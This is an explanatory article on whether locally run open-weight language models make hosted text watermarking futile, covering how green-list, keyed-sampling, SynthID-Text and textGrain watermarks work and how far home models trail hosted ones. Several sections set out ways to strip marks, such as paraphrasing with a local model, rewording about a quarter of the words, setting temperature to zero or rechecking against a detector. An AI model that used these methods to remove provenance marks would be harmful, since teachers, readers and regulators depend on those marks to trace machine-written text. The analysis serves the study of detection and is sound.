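# Do open-weight language models that run locally make watermarking and detection by hosted providers futile?

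## What is the argument that local models make hosted watermarking futile?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company puts into its language model's writing so that software can later recognise it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most people use them through a company's website or app, so the company can trace machine-written text by marking the words as its servers produce them and by keeping records of what each customer asked for. Neither method works on a model that runs on someone else's computer. Several developers publish capable models for anyone to download, and a downloaded model can write essays, reviews or emails on a laptop with no internet connection. Since at least 2023, critics have argued that this makes watermarking hosted text futile, because the people worth catching will use a model that leaves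 no mark.

### Who controls the words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026), the blogger Sean Goedecke gives the example of a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A separate and much simpler program, the sampler, then picks one of the likely tokens, partly at random, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of a sentence that calls the day's weather cold and is about to add a second adjective. "Overcast" and "grey" would both fit, while "sugary" almost certainly would not, and a random number decides between the two that fit.

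The probabilities come from the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The sampler is separate, ordinary code, and it is where companies now add their watermarks. It uses numbers generated from a secret key in place of ordinary random ones, and anyone who holds the key can later check whether a text fits it. But whoever runs the model also supplies the sampler, so they can rewrite it to leave the watermark out.

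With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, runs the sampler there, and receives every prompt. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can run it. A third-party host that serves the model (Goedecke mentions Fireworks and Groq) controls the sampler and sees the traffic. It could add a watermark by choice or because a law required it, and the original developer would have no say. A user can also download the weights and run the model at home, which makes it a local model. The user then has the weights, the sampler and the only record of the conversation, and can switch off any watermark that came with the software.

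There are three ways to tell that a machine wrote a text. In watermark detection, a program checks the text against the secret key. In provider monitoring, a company searches its own account data, prompts and stored answers for signs of misuse. A post-hoc detector, such as the commercial program Pangram, has neither key nor records and relies on the wording alone, including habits such as frequent use of the word "quietly", an example Anthropic gives. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a guide for the Brookings Institution, rated watermarks as accurate and as harder to erase or forge than the alternatives, but noted that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. A negative result from Claude's checker therefore doesn't rule out that another model, including a local one, wrote the text.

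### The five premises

Critics usually compress the futility argument into a sentence or two. Taken apart, it has five premises.

1. Local models are good enough for the writing that matters, meaning the term papers, fake reviews or propaganda that people want detection to catch. Liang, in *A Case for Watermarking Generative Models*, holds that even an "average" open-weight model already writes convincingly. Whether that is right depends on how far the models that fit on a home computer trail the hosted ones, and on whether the gap shows in this kind of writing.
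2. Nobody can impose a lasting mark on them. Since the user controls the sampler, a mark would have to sit in the weights and survive whatever the user does to them afterwards. Can anyone build one that does?
3. Nothing else gives their text away. Without a key or server records only post-hoc detectors remain, so this comes down to how well those detectors recognise text from a local model.
4. People with something to hide will switch. This is a claim about behaviour, and the test is whether people who misuse AI do in fact leave hosted services.
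5. Marking only the text of people who do not hide is worth little. To judge this, one has to ask what a hosted watermark still achieves once determined evaders have gone around it.

The argument needs all of its premises. If local models wrote noticeably worse, many people would stay with the hosted service and its watermark rather than accept lower quality. If someone could build a watermark into the weights that users could not remove, downloaded models would still mark their text. If a detector could reliably identify local text from its wording, people would have much less reason to switch. And if most misuse stays on hosted services anyway, out of habit or laziness, the availability of local models matters less. Even if every determined evader has left, a watermark may still be useful on the text of people who do not try to hide, so without the premise that it is not, the argument shows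 only that evaders can escape.

Specialists already agree on part of the second premise. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, observed that existing watermarks do not suit open models because they are added as the text is generated and depend on keeping the model's parameters secret. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) adds that whoever runs an open model has full control over how it picks tokens. Pan (2026), in *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output*, makes the same point for working programmers. These objections apply to the watermarks companies use now and do not rule out a different kind built into the weights, which the two research papers treat as worth pursuing.

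### Writing and rewriting

A person can use a local model in two ways to get around a hosted watermark. The local model can write the text from a prompt that no company ever sees, or it can reword a hosted model's text until the watermark is gone. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a university commentary in Monash Lens on the controversy over Claude's watermark, describes both methods. It says a "committed cheat" can have a second AI swap out the words, or can use an open-weight model on their own hardware from the start.

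Rewording an essay requires much less of the local model than writing one. Writing a persuasive essay takes knowledge and some sense of structure, but when the hosted model has already supplied the content, the local model only needs to change the phrasing while keeping the meaning. The rewriting form of the argument therefore needs only a weak version of the first premise, and evidence that home computers run inferior models barely counts against it.

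Someone who requests a thousand fake reviews from a hosted model and rewords them with a local one escapes the watermark but is as exposed to provider monitoring as before. The hosted company has still received the prompt, knows which account it came from, and may have stored the original answer. Watermarking and monitoring both fail only when the local model does all the writing. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka pointed out that rewording could also make the text worse, because a rewriter does not know which words carry the watermark and so has to change many of them. A user who chose the hosted model for its better prose would then lose some of that advantage.

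Rewriting also does not strictly require a local model, since a translation service or a rival company's unmarked chatbot can do it. Local models matter in this form of the argument because they would still be available even if every company complied with a marking rule.

### Who has made the argument

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who designed an early watermark for language models while working at OpenAI, raised much of the problem himself. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that his scheme would survive inserted or deleted words and reordered paragraphs. But he did not know how to defend it against a student who asks for a term paper in French and puts it through Google Translate, or who has a weaker model paraphrase the output. He also described as an open problem how to bury a mark in published weights that no one could remove without more or less retraining the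 model from scratch. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he later granted that watermarking might look like "a losing battle" and asked whether one could mark the underlying ideas of a text instead of its wording.

*Watermarking considered overrated?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people with access to a model's weights can bypass its watermark. To protect the watermark, companies would have to deny outside researchers access to the insides of their models. The post argues that protecting the watermark does not justify this, since some of those researchers do useful safety work. It adds that readers usually want to know whether the person named on a text stands behind it, which a digital signature can show. The argument that watermarking is futile appears in the replies, where one commenter called watermarking "a lost cause" because an evader can always turn to an open-source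 model, for instance to paraphrase the marked text. Other commenters disputed parts of this argument. One expected that many spammers are too unsophisticated to remove a watermark even when they have good reason to. Another said developers could use watermarks to filter machine text out of the training data for new models, a benefit that does not depend on catching anyone.

The digital-rights group EFF made the case to a wider public at a time when the big companies did not watermark their text. It argued that a less sophisticated AI not subject to any marking requirement could reword watermarked text, and that states running disinformation campaigns would build their own models without watermarks. It also asserted the third premise, calling the post-hoc detectors of the day "so inaccurate as to be dangerous". It was less firm on the fifth, allowing that watermarks might help readers understand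 reshared material when nobody means to deceive.

In August 2024 the argument was still mainly about competition between companies. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had a working watermark it had not released, and that in a company survey nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) argued that a determined cheat could choose among several capable models without watermarks, so a watermark would be "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" for the company that added it. This version of the argument hardly depends on local models. A legal duty on all the large vendors to mark their output would answer most of it, and the European Union's AI Act has imposed one since August 2026.

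Goedecke, writing about a month before that duty took effect, gave the argument its strongest form because he assumed that the law might succeed. If every provider had to watermark, people could still remove the mark because, he wrote, "even tiny local models are good enough to paraphrase text". He also expected some kind of free public checker, which would let an evader keep rewording a passage until the result came back negative. Companies cannot easily prevent this by keeping the checker secret. EFF had pointed out that a secret checker is much less useful, since every request, private messages included, would have to go to the company that made the mark. Goedecke's version does not depend on a careless or foreign vendor, and the local model only has to paraphrase. It establishes that a person who wants to remove the mark can, but not how many people will want to.

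The reaction to Claude's watermark in August 2026 made the argument widely known, though much of the anger had other causes. Monash Lens reported that many users cancelled their subscriptions, some of them worried that readers would take a trace of Claude as proof that it had done all the work. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), John Gruber objected to the watermark's effect on prose. Users could also still get unmarked text from a hosted rival, since OpenAI's watermarking efforts then centred on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

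The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the watermark, named evasion as his main real concern. He granted that cheats could scramble the text or use a local model, and might then cite the negative result as proof of innocence, which could leave a teacher worse off than with no test. But he thought few would bother, because anyone can already run machine text through the detector Pangram repeatedly until it passes as human, and he observed that "approximately no one does". That is some evidence against the premise that people will switch to local models, but he would not have noticed those who evaded detection successfully. Mowshowitz also reproduced a comment by Eleanor Berger, who was not worried about this watermark but felt drawn towards open models because a supplier might alter the output for its own ends. If that feeling is common, some people will switch even though they have no use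 of AI to hide.

Goedecke returned to the subject after the announcement in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, arguing that a watermark will catch no one who now passes off AI text successfully. He wrote that careful readers can already recognise most such text, and that a suspicious reader could check the rest with Pangram. "No one" seems too strong. A student who tells Claude to avoid its usual mannerisms and pastes in the result unchanged may well get past a reader, and perhaps past Pangram, but the change of style would not remove the watermark, which is in the sampler's choices. More seriously, his point conflicts with the futility argument. Both count against watermarking, but his assumes that detectors already recognise most machine text, while the futility argument needs them to fail on text from local models. EFF thought they did fail, and dangerously.

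## How does a hosted model's text watermark work, and why does it need control of the server?

A watermark detector checks whether a text's tokens agree with a secret key more often than chance would allow. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the Nature paper behind Google's SynthID-Text, describes the usual parts of such a scheme. A seed generator turns the key, usually together with the last few tokens, into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. A sampling algorithm uses those numbers to pick the next token. A scoring function then recomputes the numbers from the finished text and measures how well the tokens match them. Published watermarks differ mostly in the sampling algorithm.

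### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme that is easiest to follow, which generates each new token in four steps.

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which ordinary software would convert straight into a probability.
2. The watermarking software scrambles the previous token into a number, using a secret rule, and starts a random number generator from it.
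3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds relative to any red token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "overcast" and "grey" were equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. The lists depend on the previous token, so the watermark doesn't favour "grey" throughout the text. The paper also describes a "hard" version that bans red tokens, which leaves a stronger mark but can stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

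To test a text, someone who knows the secret rule rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will land on green a fraction γ of the time, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The test measures how far the actual count G exceeds that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

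In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance alone gives an average of 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the count is 100, z is about 8.2, which fewer than one unmarked text in a trillion would reach. If the count is only 65, z is about 2.4, and roughly one unmarked text in a hundred would score at least that high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of z = 4, which here means at least 75 green tokens. At that threshold, about three in 100,000 unmarked texts are falsely flagged. The text with 65 green tokens would pass as unmarked, even if a watermarked model had written it. A looser threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch it, but a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would then wrongly flag about 100 of them.

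The researchers tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, which continued news-like passages for 200 tokens. With half the vocabulary green and δ at 2, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts at the strict threshold. Most of the texts it missed were passages where the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing something it had memorised. Repetition can also cause human text to be flagged as watermarked. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times contains fifty green tokens from that pair alone. The researchers therefore recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

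### Aaronson's keyed sampling

Green lists alter the model's probabilities, which slightly changes its writing. Scott Aaronson devised a scheme at OpenAI in 2022 that avoids this. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. As Aaronson explained on AXRP, the software then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability that the model assigned to that token.

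Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "damp" 0.1, and the key produces r values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. The scores, r^(1/p), are then about 0.32, 0.70 and 0.60, so the software writes "grey". "Damp" had the highest r, but the exponent lowers the scores of unlikely words more. Over many draws, the software still picks each word with exactly the probability the model gave it, so it picks "overcast" 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark. This works because picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(r)/p. For a random r, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p, and the chance that a given event comes first is proportional to its rate.

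Researchers call a scheme with this property distortion-free. *TTMark* (2026) defines this as the marked model's probabilities, averaged over all possible keys, being identical to the original ones. Anyone with the key can still detect the mark by recomputing r for each token. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but skew towards 1 in marked text. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text, whereas the "grey" above contributes 2.3.

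In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a November 2022 talk, Aaronson said that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype and that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal. He also explained why OpenAI shouldn't just store every output and search for matches. Answering queries about one text could reveal how other customers use the service, and a match would mean little for text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred primes.

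A drawback of this scheme is that the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so people who send the same prompt tend to get the same answer.

### The SynthID-Text tournament

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It draws a set of candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every candidate a score of 0 or 1 for the first round. Candidates are paired, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. Each later round uses a new set of scores, and the model outputs the token that wins the final round.

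With four candidates, there are two rounds. Suppose the model draws "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "damp", and only "grey" scores 1 in the first round. "Grey" beats the first "overcast", while the second "overcast" ties with "damp" and wins the coin toss. If "grey" scores 1 again in the final and "overcast" scores 0, the model writes "grey". A detector with the key recalculates the scores of every word and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

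Without the key, all four candidates are equally likely to win. They were drawn according to the model's probabilities, so the winner follows those probabilities too, and on average the tournament doesn't distort them. Nature Asia's summary of the paper describes a second mode that gives up some quality for a stronger watermark. Google tested the quality-preserving mode on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no decline in quality. The watermark required negligible extra computation.

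Anthropic says Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, and compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi could recognize its digits in a record of the game. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* described Claude's watermark as a green-list scheme, which conflicts with Anthropic's account. The difference matters to people who worry that watermarking will harm Claude's prose, because a green list pushes the model towards particular words, while SynthID-Text's distortion-free tournament, averaged over keys, does not.

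### Text with few choices

A watermark can affect the text only where more than one next word is plausible. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work and has reached "Principia". Nearly all the probability is then on "Mathematica". In a tournament, every candidate would be that word, so the result would carry no trace of the key. A green list would also have little effect, because if "Mathematica" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, a δ of 2 lowers it only to about 99.3%.

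Such moments are common. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) examined popular open-weight models and found that in about 90% of cases a single candidate for the next token had more than half the probability. Most tokens in a fluent text therefore provide little evidence of the key, so the detector has to combine evidence from many tokens and works better on longer texts. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported OpenAI's own tests, which used a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked text. The detector found the company's new watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics.

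Code has the same problem, since a program often breaks if one symbol changes. If syntax dictates 160 of the 200 tokens in the earlier green-list test with γ = 0.25, about 40 of those will be green by chance. If half of the 40 tokens that the model chooses freely are also green, the total is 60 and z is only 1.6. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposed leaving predictable tokens out of the count. The 40 free tokens alone include 20 green ones, where chance would give 10, so z rises to about 3.7. But to identify the predictable tokens, the detector needs a language model as well as the key.

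The same limit protects people who use a chatbot as a proofreader. Anthropic notes that if Claude corrects only the grammar of a human essay, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect. A translation can carry the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. Axios pointed out that press officers who have Claude tidy up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI watermark on them. A positive result shows that Claude probably processed a text at some point, but not who had the ideas or wrote the first version.

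### Where the key enters

In all of these schemes, the software uses the key after the model computes its probabilities and before it picks a token, so the weights don't change. Aaronson described his watermark as a wrapper around the neural network, and Raschka noted that Claude's requires no retraining. A company can therefore mark an existing model's text by changing the code that serves it. Someone who runs the weights with different code gets text with no watermark to remove.

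Google adds its SynthID-Text watermark to Gemini's output on its own servers, but its open-weight Gemma models appear to come without it. In *Reverse Engineering SynthID*, Torchia, a developer who had run Gemma in a web browser, went through the code and found no watermarking step. He concluded that SynthID is part of the service around Gemini and is not in the downloaded Gemma weights. This is one programmer's reading, but it fits how Google distributes the watermark. Google DeepMind's guide to the published code, *SynthID Text* (2024), describes the code as a separate library and a reference implementation not meant for production use. Someone who wants watermarked text from a Gemma model at home has to add watermarking software and choose a key. Google's detector would still not recognise the text, because Google uses a different key for Gemini.

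If a developer shipped the watermarking code and the key with the weights, some users would delete the code. Even if nobody did, anyone could read the key out of the download. They could then write text that carries the company's mark and pass it off as the model's work, or check their own text and revise it until the mark disappeared. A study for the European Commission (2026) counts resistance to forgery among the things that make a marking technique reliable. A company can prevent forgery only while the key is secret, so it needs the server to protect the key as well as to enforce the marking.

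Aaronson said in 2022 that his scheme would "crucially exploit the fact that OpenAI controls its own servers". A watermark that did not depend on the server would have to be part of the weights. Aaronson later raised this as an open problem, and none of these three schemes provides such a watermark.

Even on a company's own servers, the watermark depends on the sampler's settings. Customers using a model's programming interface can often adjust the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the watermark key has no effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the watermark reliably when a customer changes the temperature or two related settings. The company could prevent this by blocking those changes on its servers,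 but it can't block them for someone who runs a model at home.

### Which hosted models carry a mark

OpenAI had a prototype text watermark in 2022 but took almost four years to release one. When Aaronson gave his talk, he hoped that future versions of GPT would include his scheme. OpenAI shelved it and released a different watermark in October 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act.

Google was already using SynthID-Text in Gemini when it published the code in October 2024, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Publishing the code doesn't reveal the watermark in Gemini's text, because the watermark depends on a secret key.

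Anthropic marks text from every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, wherever the customer is. It said it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The marking also applies when customers reach supported models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. The law allows a transition period for models launched before August, and Anthropic has been working backwards through them. By November it listed text watermarks for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, among others. Four older models still on the list, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had only part of the marking that newer ones carry.

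OpenAI's coverage is narrower. The company called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October. Rijo reported that text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would carry the mark by default only for eligible users in the EU, with the rollout taking several weeks. Business customers who use OpenAI's programming interface can turn the watermark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Someone who wants unmarked text from a leading model can therefore still get it from OpenAI without downloading anything. This weakens the claim that hosted watermarks will drive people to local models, at least for now. It also makes the present rollout a poor test of what watermarking could do if every large provider applied it.

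OpenAI calls its new watermark textGrain. The Chinese journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reported a simplified example from Li Xiang, the technical paper's first author. In the example, a model describing the weather is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, as in Aaronson's scheme, but a single key does not fully determine the choice, so the same prompt can still produce different answers. OpenAI sets a budget for how much of the randomness in the model's word choice the key may use up, and a larger budget gives a stronger mark.

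Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet opened its text detector to the public, though Goedecke expected free public checkers. Anthropic's is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU, and for businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and its tool reports only whether it finds a mark, without identifying the user or revealing the prompt. OpenAI cited the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. It is more confident about images and audio, and *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes its public tool for checking them. Restricting the text detectors makes it harder to evade them by trial and error, but leaves most readers with no way to check a suspicious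 email or review.

### What editing does to the mark

Light editing leaves much of a watermark in place, which the detector can still find by adding up evidence from the whole text. For their hard version, Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a severe case in which an opponent who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text, choosing each so that it spoils the next token as well. The text still has 600 green tokens, compared with 500 expected by chance, so z is about 6.3. They concluded that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of it or more.

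The marks now in use are gentler, and the evidence for textGrain is less encouraging. 樊 reported that OpenAI's detector found 92% of marked 400-token texts before editing, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after a quarter were replaced. One reason for such a steep fall applies to schemes that build their random numbers from the preceding tokens. Changing a word spoils the check on that word and on the words that follow it. If the numbers depend on the previous four tokens, a position counts only when five tokens in a row have survived. Random changes to one token in ten would leave about 59% of positions usable, and changes to one in four would leave about 24%.

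textGrain may also be harder to detect after editing because of the freedom it leaves to chance. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied increasingly long texts of n tokens. In their model, the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks as n^(−p), and the model's freedom to choose another word shrinks as n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. They proved that the basic form of textGrain is detectable only if 2p + 2q is below 1, whereas for Aaronson's scheme 2p + q has to be below 1. With q at 0.2, p can rise to nearly 0.4 under Aaronson's scheme but only to 0.3 under textGrain. The difference vanishes for completely unpredictable text, where q is zero. It also vanishes if the detector for Aaronson's scheme just adds up a score for each token, as he proposed, because that simple test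 has the stricter limit too. A company would have to use a better detector to benefit from the older scheme's advantage.

Thorough rewriting defeats all of these schemes, because once someone has replaced nearly all the wording, the new tokens have no connection with the key. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite will remove Claude's watermark, but adds that one can then argue about whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person did the rewriting, but not if another model did. If the second model is hosted and its owner watermarks its output, the new version will carry that owner's watermark, just as a translation by Claude carries Claude's.

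## How far behind hosted models are the models that run on a home computer?

A model run on a home computer to rewrite text adds no watermark of its own, but it must fit in the computer's memory, which limits how capable it can be. A model with 27 billion weights, or parameters, needs about 54 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, more than almost any home graphics card has. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model needs about 13.5 GB.

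### What a home computer can hold

The model also needs working memory while it runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the total memory needed to run a 27-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 GB. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, a typical figure for 4-bit models, the parameters take 14.6 GB. A cache of intermediate results for every token so far takes about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens (some 6,000 words), and other overheads take about 2 GB. The total is 23.8 GB, so the model only just fits. The 32 GB RTX 5090, which Epoch AI priced at under $2,500, can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters.

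Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, need a larger cache. Some average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would bring the cache to about 16 GB. The 27-billion-parameter model would then no longer fit on the smaller card unless the user also compressed the cache. Someone who only wants an essay can often turn the reasoning off.

Apple's laptops share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics chip, so an expensive MacBook can hold larger models than a gaming card. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) looked at what fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB, the most Apple offered. One option was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that a programmer had compressed to 80.8 GB by storing most of its weights at around 2 bits. Its published score on a widely used index was 47, compared with 46 for Qwen3.6 27B, which took up only 15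 GB.

Those scores come from the full-precision versions. The same article estimates that a 4-bit copy of a model like Qwen3.6 27B typically loses one to three points, so published results slightly overstate how well the models people run at home perform.

Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read the model's weights, because it has to read them again for every token. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the computer must read about 40 GB each time, which limited the top MacBook Pro of late 2024 to 8 to 12 tokens a second. Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the weights into groups and uses only a few groups per token. They need as much memory as other models of their size but run much faster.

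*LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (Couch, 2026) reports the speed of one of these models, Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, on a 2024 MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. The model has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion for each token. It took seven seconds to read a 5,000-token prompt and then wrote about 53 tokens a second. Couch cited about 44 tokens a second for Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's service, though the two measurements are not strictly comparable. At 53 tokens a second, a 600-word essay takes around 15 seconds. Even at 10 tokens a second it takes less than a minute and a half, which is fast enough for writing essays or fake reviews, though frustrating for interactive programming.

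### Epoch AI's estimate of the lag

Epoch AI used its memory limits to estimate how far home models trailed the best models of any kind up to August 2025. It collected the strongest open-weight models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 period and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090 period. It then fitted one straight line to these models' record scores over time and another to the record scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

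The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. It was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and 12.4 months on LM Arena. Epoch AI summarized the lag as 6 to 12 months. The first three figures are similar partly because the Intelligence Index included GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro at the time.

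LM Arena is the closest of the four to ordinary writing, and it showed the longest lag. Visitors see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In summer 2025, the small model Qwen3 30B-A3B had a rating of 1,382 and OpenAI's new GPT-5 had 1,461. The 79-point gap implies that voters would prefer the small model's answer about 39% of the time, so many readers can still prefer an answer from a model that is a year behind. Small models' ratings were also rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

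### Home models in 2026

*Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that models small enough to run on a home computer had caught up with some versions of GPT-5 by April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, level with the low setting. GPT-5 was eight months old by then, and the best hosted models had reached 57. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5 27B still scored 37 and used about a quarter as many tokens.

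Couch saw the same jump in a small programming test, in which a model had to move code into a new function. Four months earlier, none of the models that ran comfortably on his laptop had succeeded in ten attempts. A larger one, Qwen 3 Coder 30B, had succeeded seven times, but he judged it much too slow for interactive work. In the newer test, Gemma 4 and a Qwen3.5 model each succeeded nine times. He still thought Gemma 4 was nowhere near as good a general programming partner as Claude Opus 4.6.

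Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B in August. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below two open-weight models with 28 and 63 times as many parameters (Willison, 2026). The leading hosted model that month, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The newest home-sized model is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December 2026. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reported that it scored 25 on a new and much harder version of the index. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on that version, and the hosted GPT-6 Luna scores 28. OpenAI has a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was in second place in November, behind a model from Anthropic.

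自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) reported that a quantized copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a 24 GB graphics card. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B*, noted that the model has about 20.5 billion parameters in lookup tables on top of the 35 billion in its name. At 4 bits per parameter, the main weights need 17.5 GB and the tables another 10 GB, which is more than the card can hold, so the tables presumably have to be compressed further or kept in the computer's ordinary memory.

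The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, better shows how far home models are behind the best ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its statistical method, which places the capability of every AI system and the difficulty of every benchmark on a single scale, so that systems can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives a score of 144 for the hosted version of a home-sized model from February 2026 and 173 for the best model Epoch AI tracks. The gap is 29 points, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart, differ by 8. Some of the gap reflects the Qwen model's age, since newer small models have improved on it. OpenAI's o3, released ten months before the Qwen model, scored 147, so the lag on this scale was also roughly a year.

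The hardware people need has also become cheaper. Couch described his laptop as much nicer than the typical one, and a top gaming card is a luxury. But Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which uses a separate scale called the Progress Index, scores K2 Horizon 7B at 263 and Gemma 4 31B at 254. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so a mid-range laptop can now run a model that, by the Progress Index, is at least as capable as Gemma 4 31B, which matched GPT-5's low setting in April.

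### The largest open-weight models

People often quote a much shorter lag for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day, it took the strongest open model and looked for the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of the simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

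The four-month lag covers models of any size, and hardly anyone can run the best ones at home. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, according to Willison. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would need 850 GB of memory, or 36 graphics cards with 24 GB each. Most people who use such a model get it from its developer or a third-party host, which can still watermark the output and monitor use. The four-month lag therefore indicates how good a service outside the big American companies can be. For text that no company sees, the relevant lag is the longer one for models that fit on a home computer.

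### What a match with an older model hides

Benchmarks can make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers may train on material that resembles the tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Some of the extra lag on private benchmarks may have other causes. Researchers often run these tests through third-party hosts, which sometimes serve open models with faults that lower their scores, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks.

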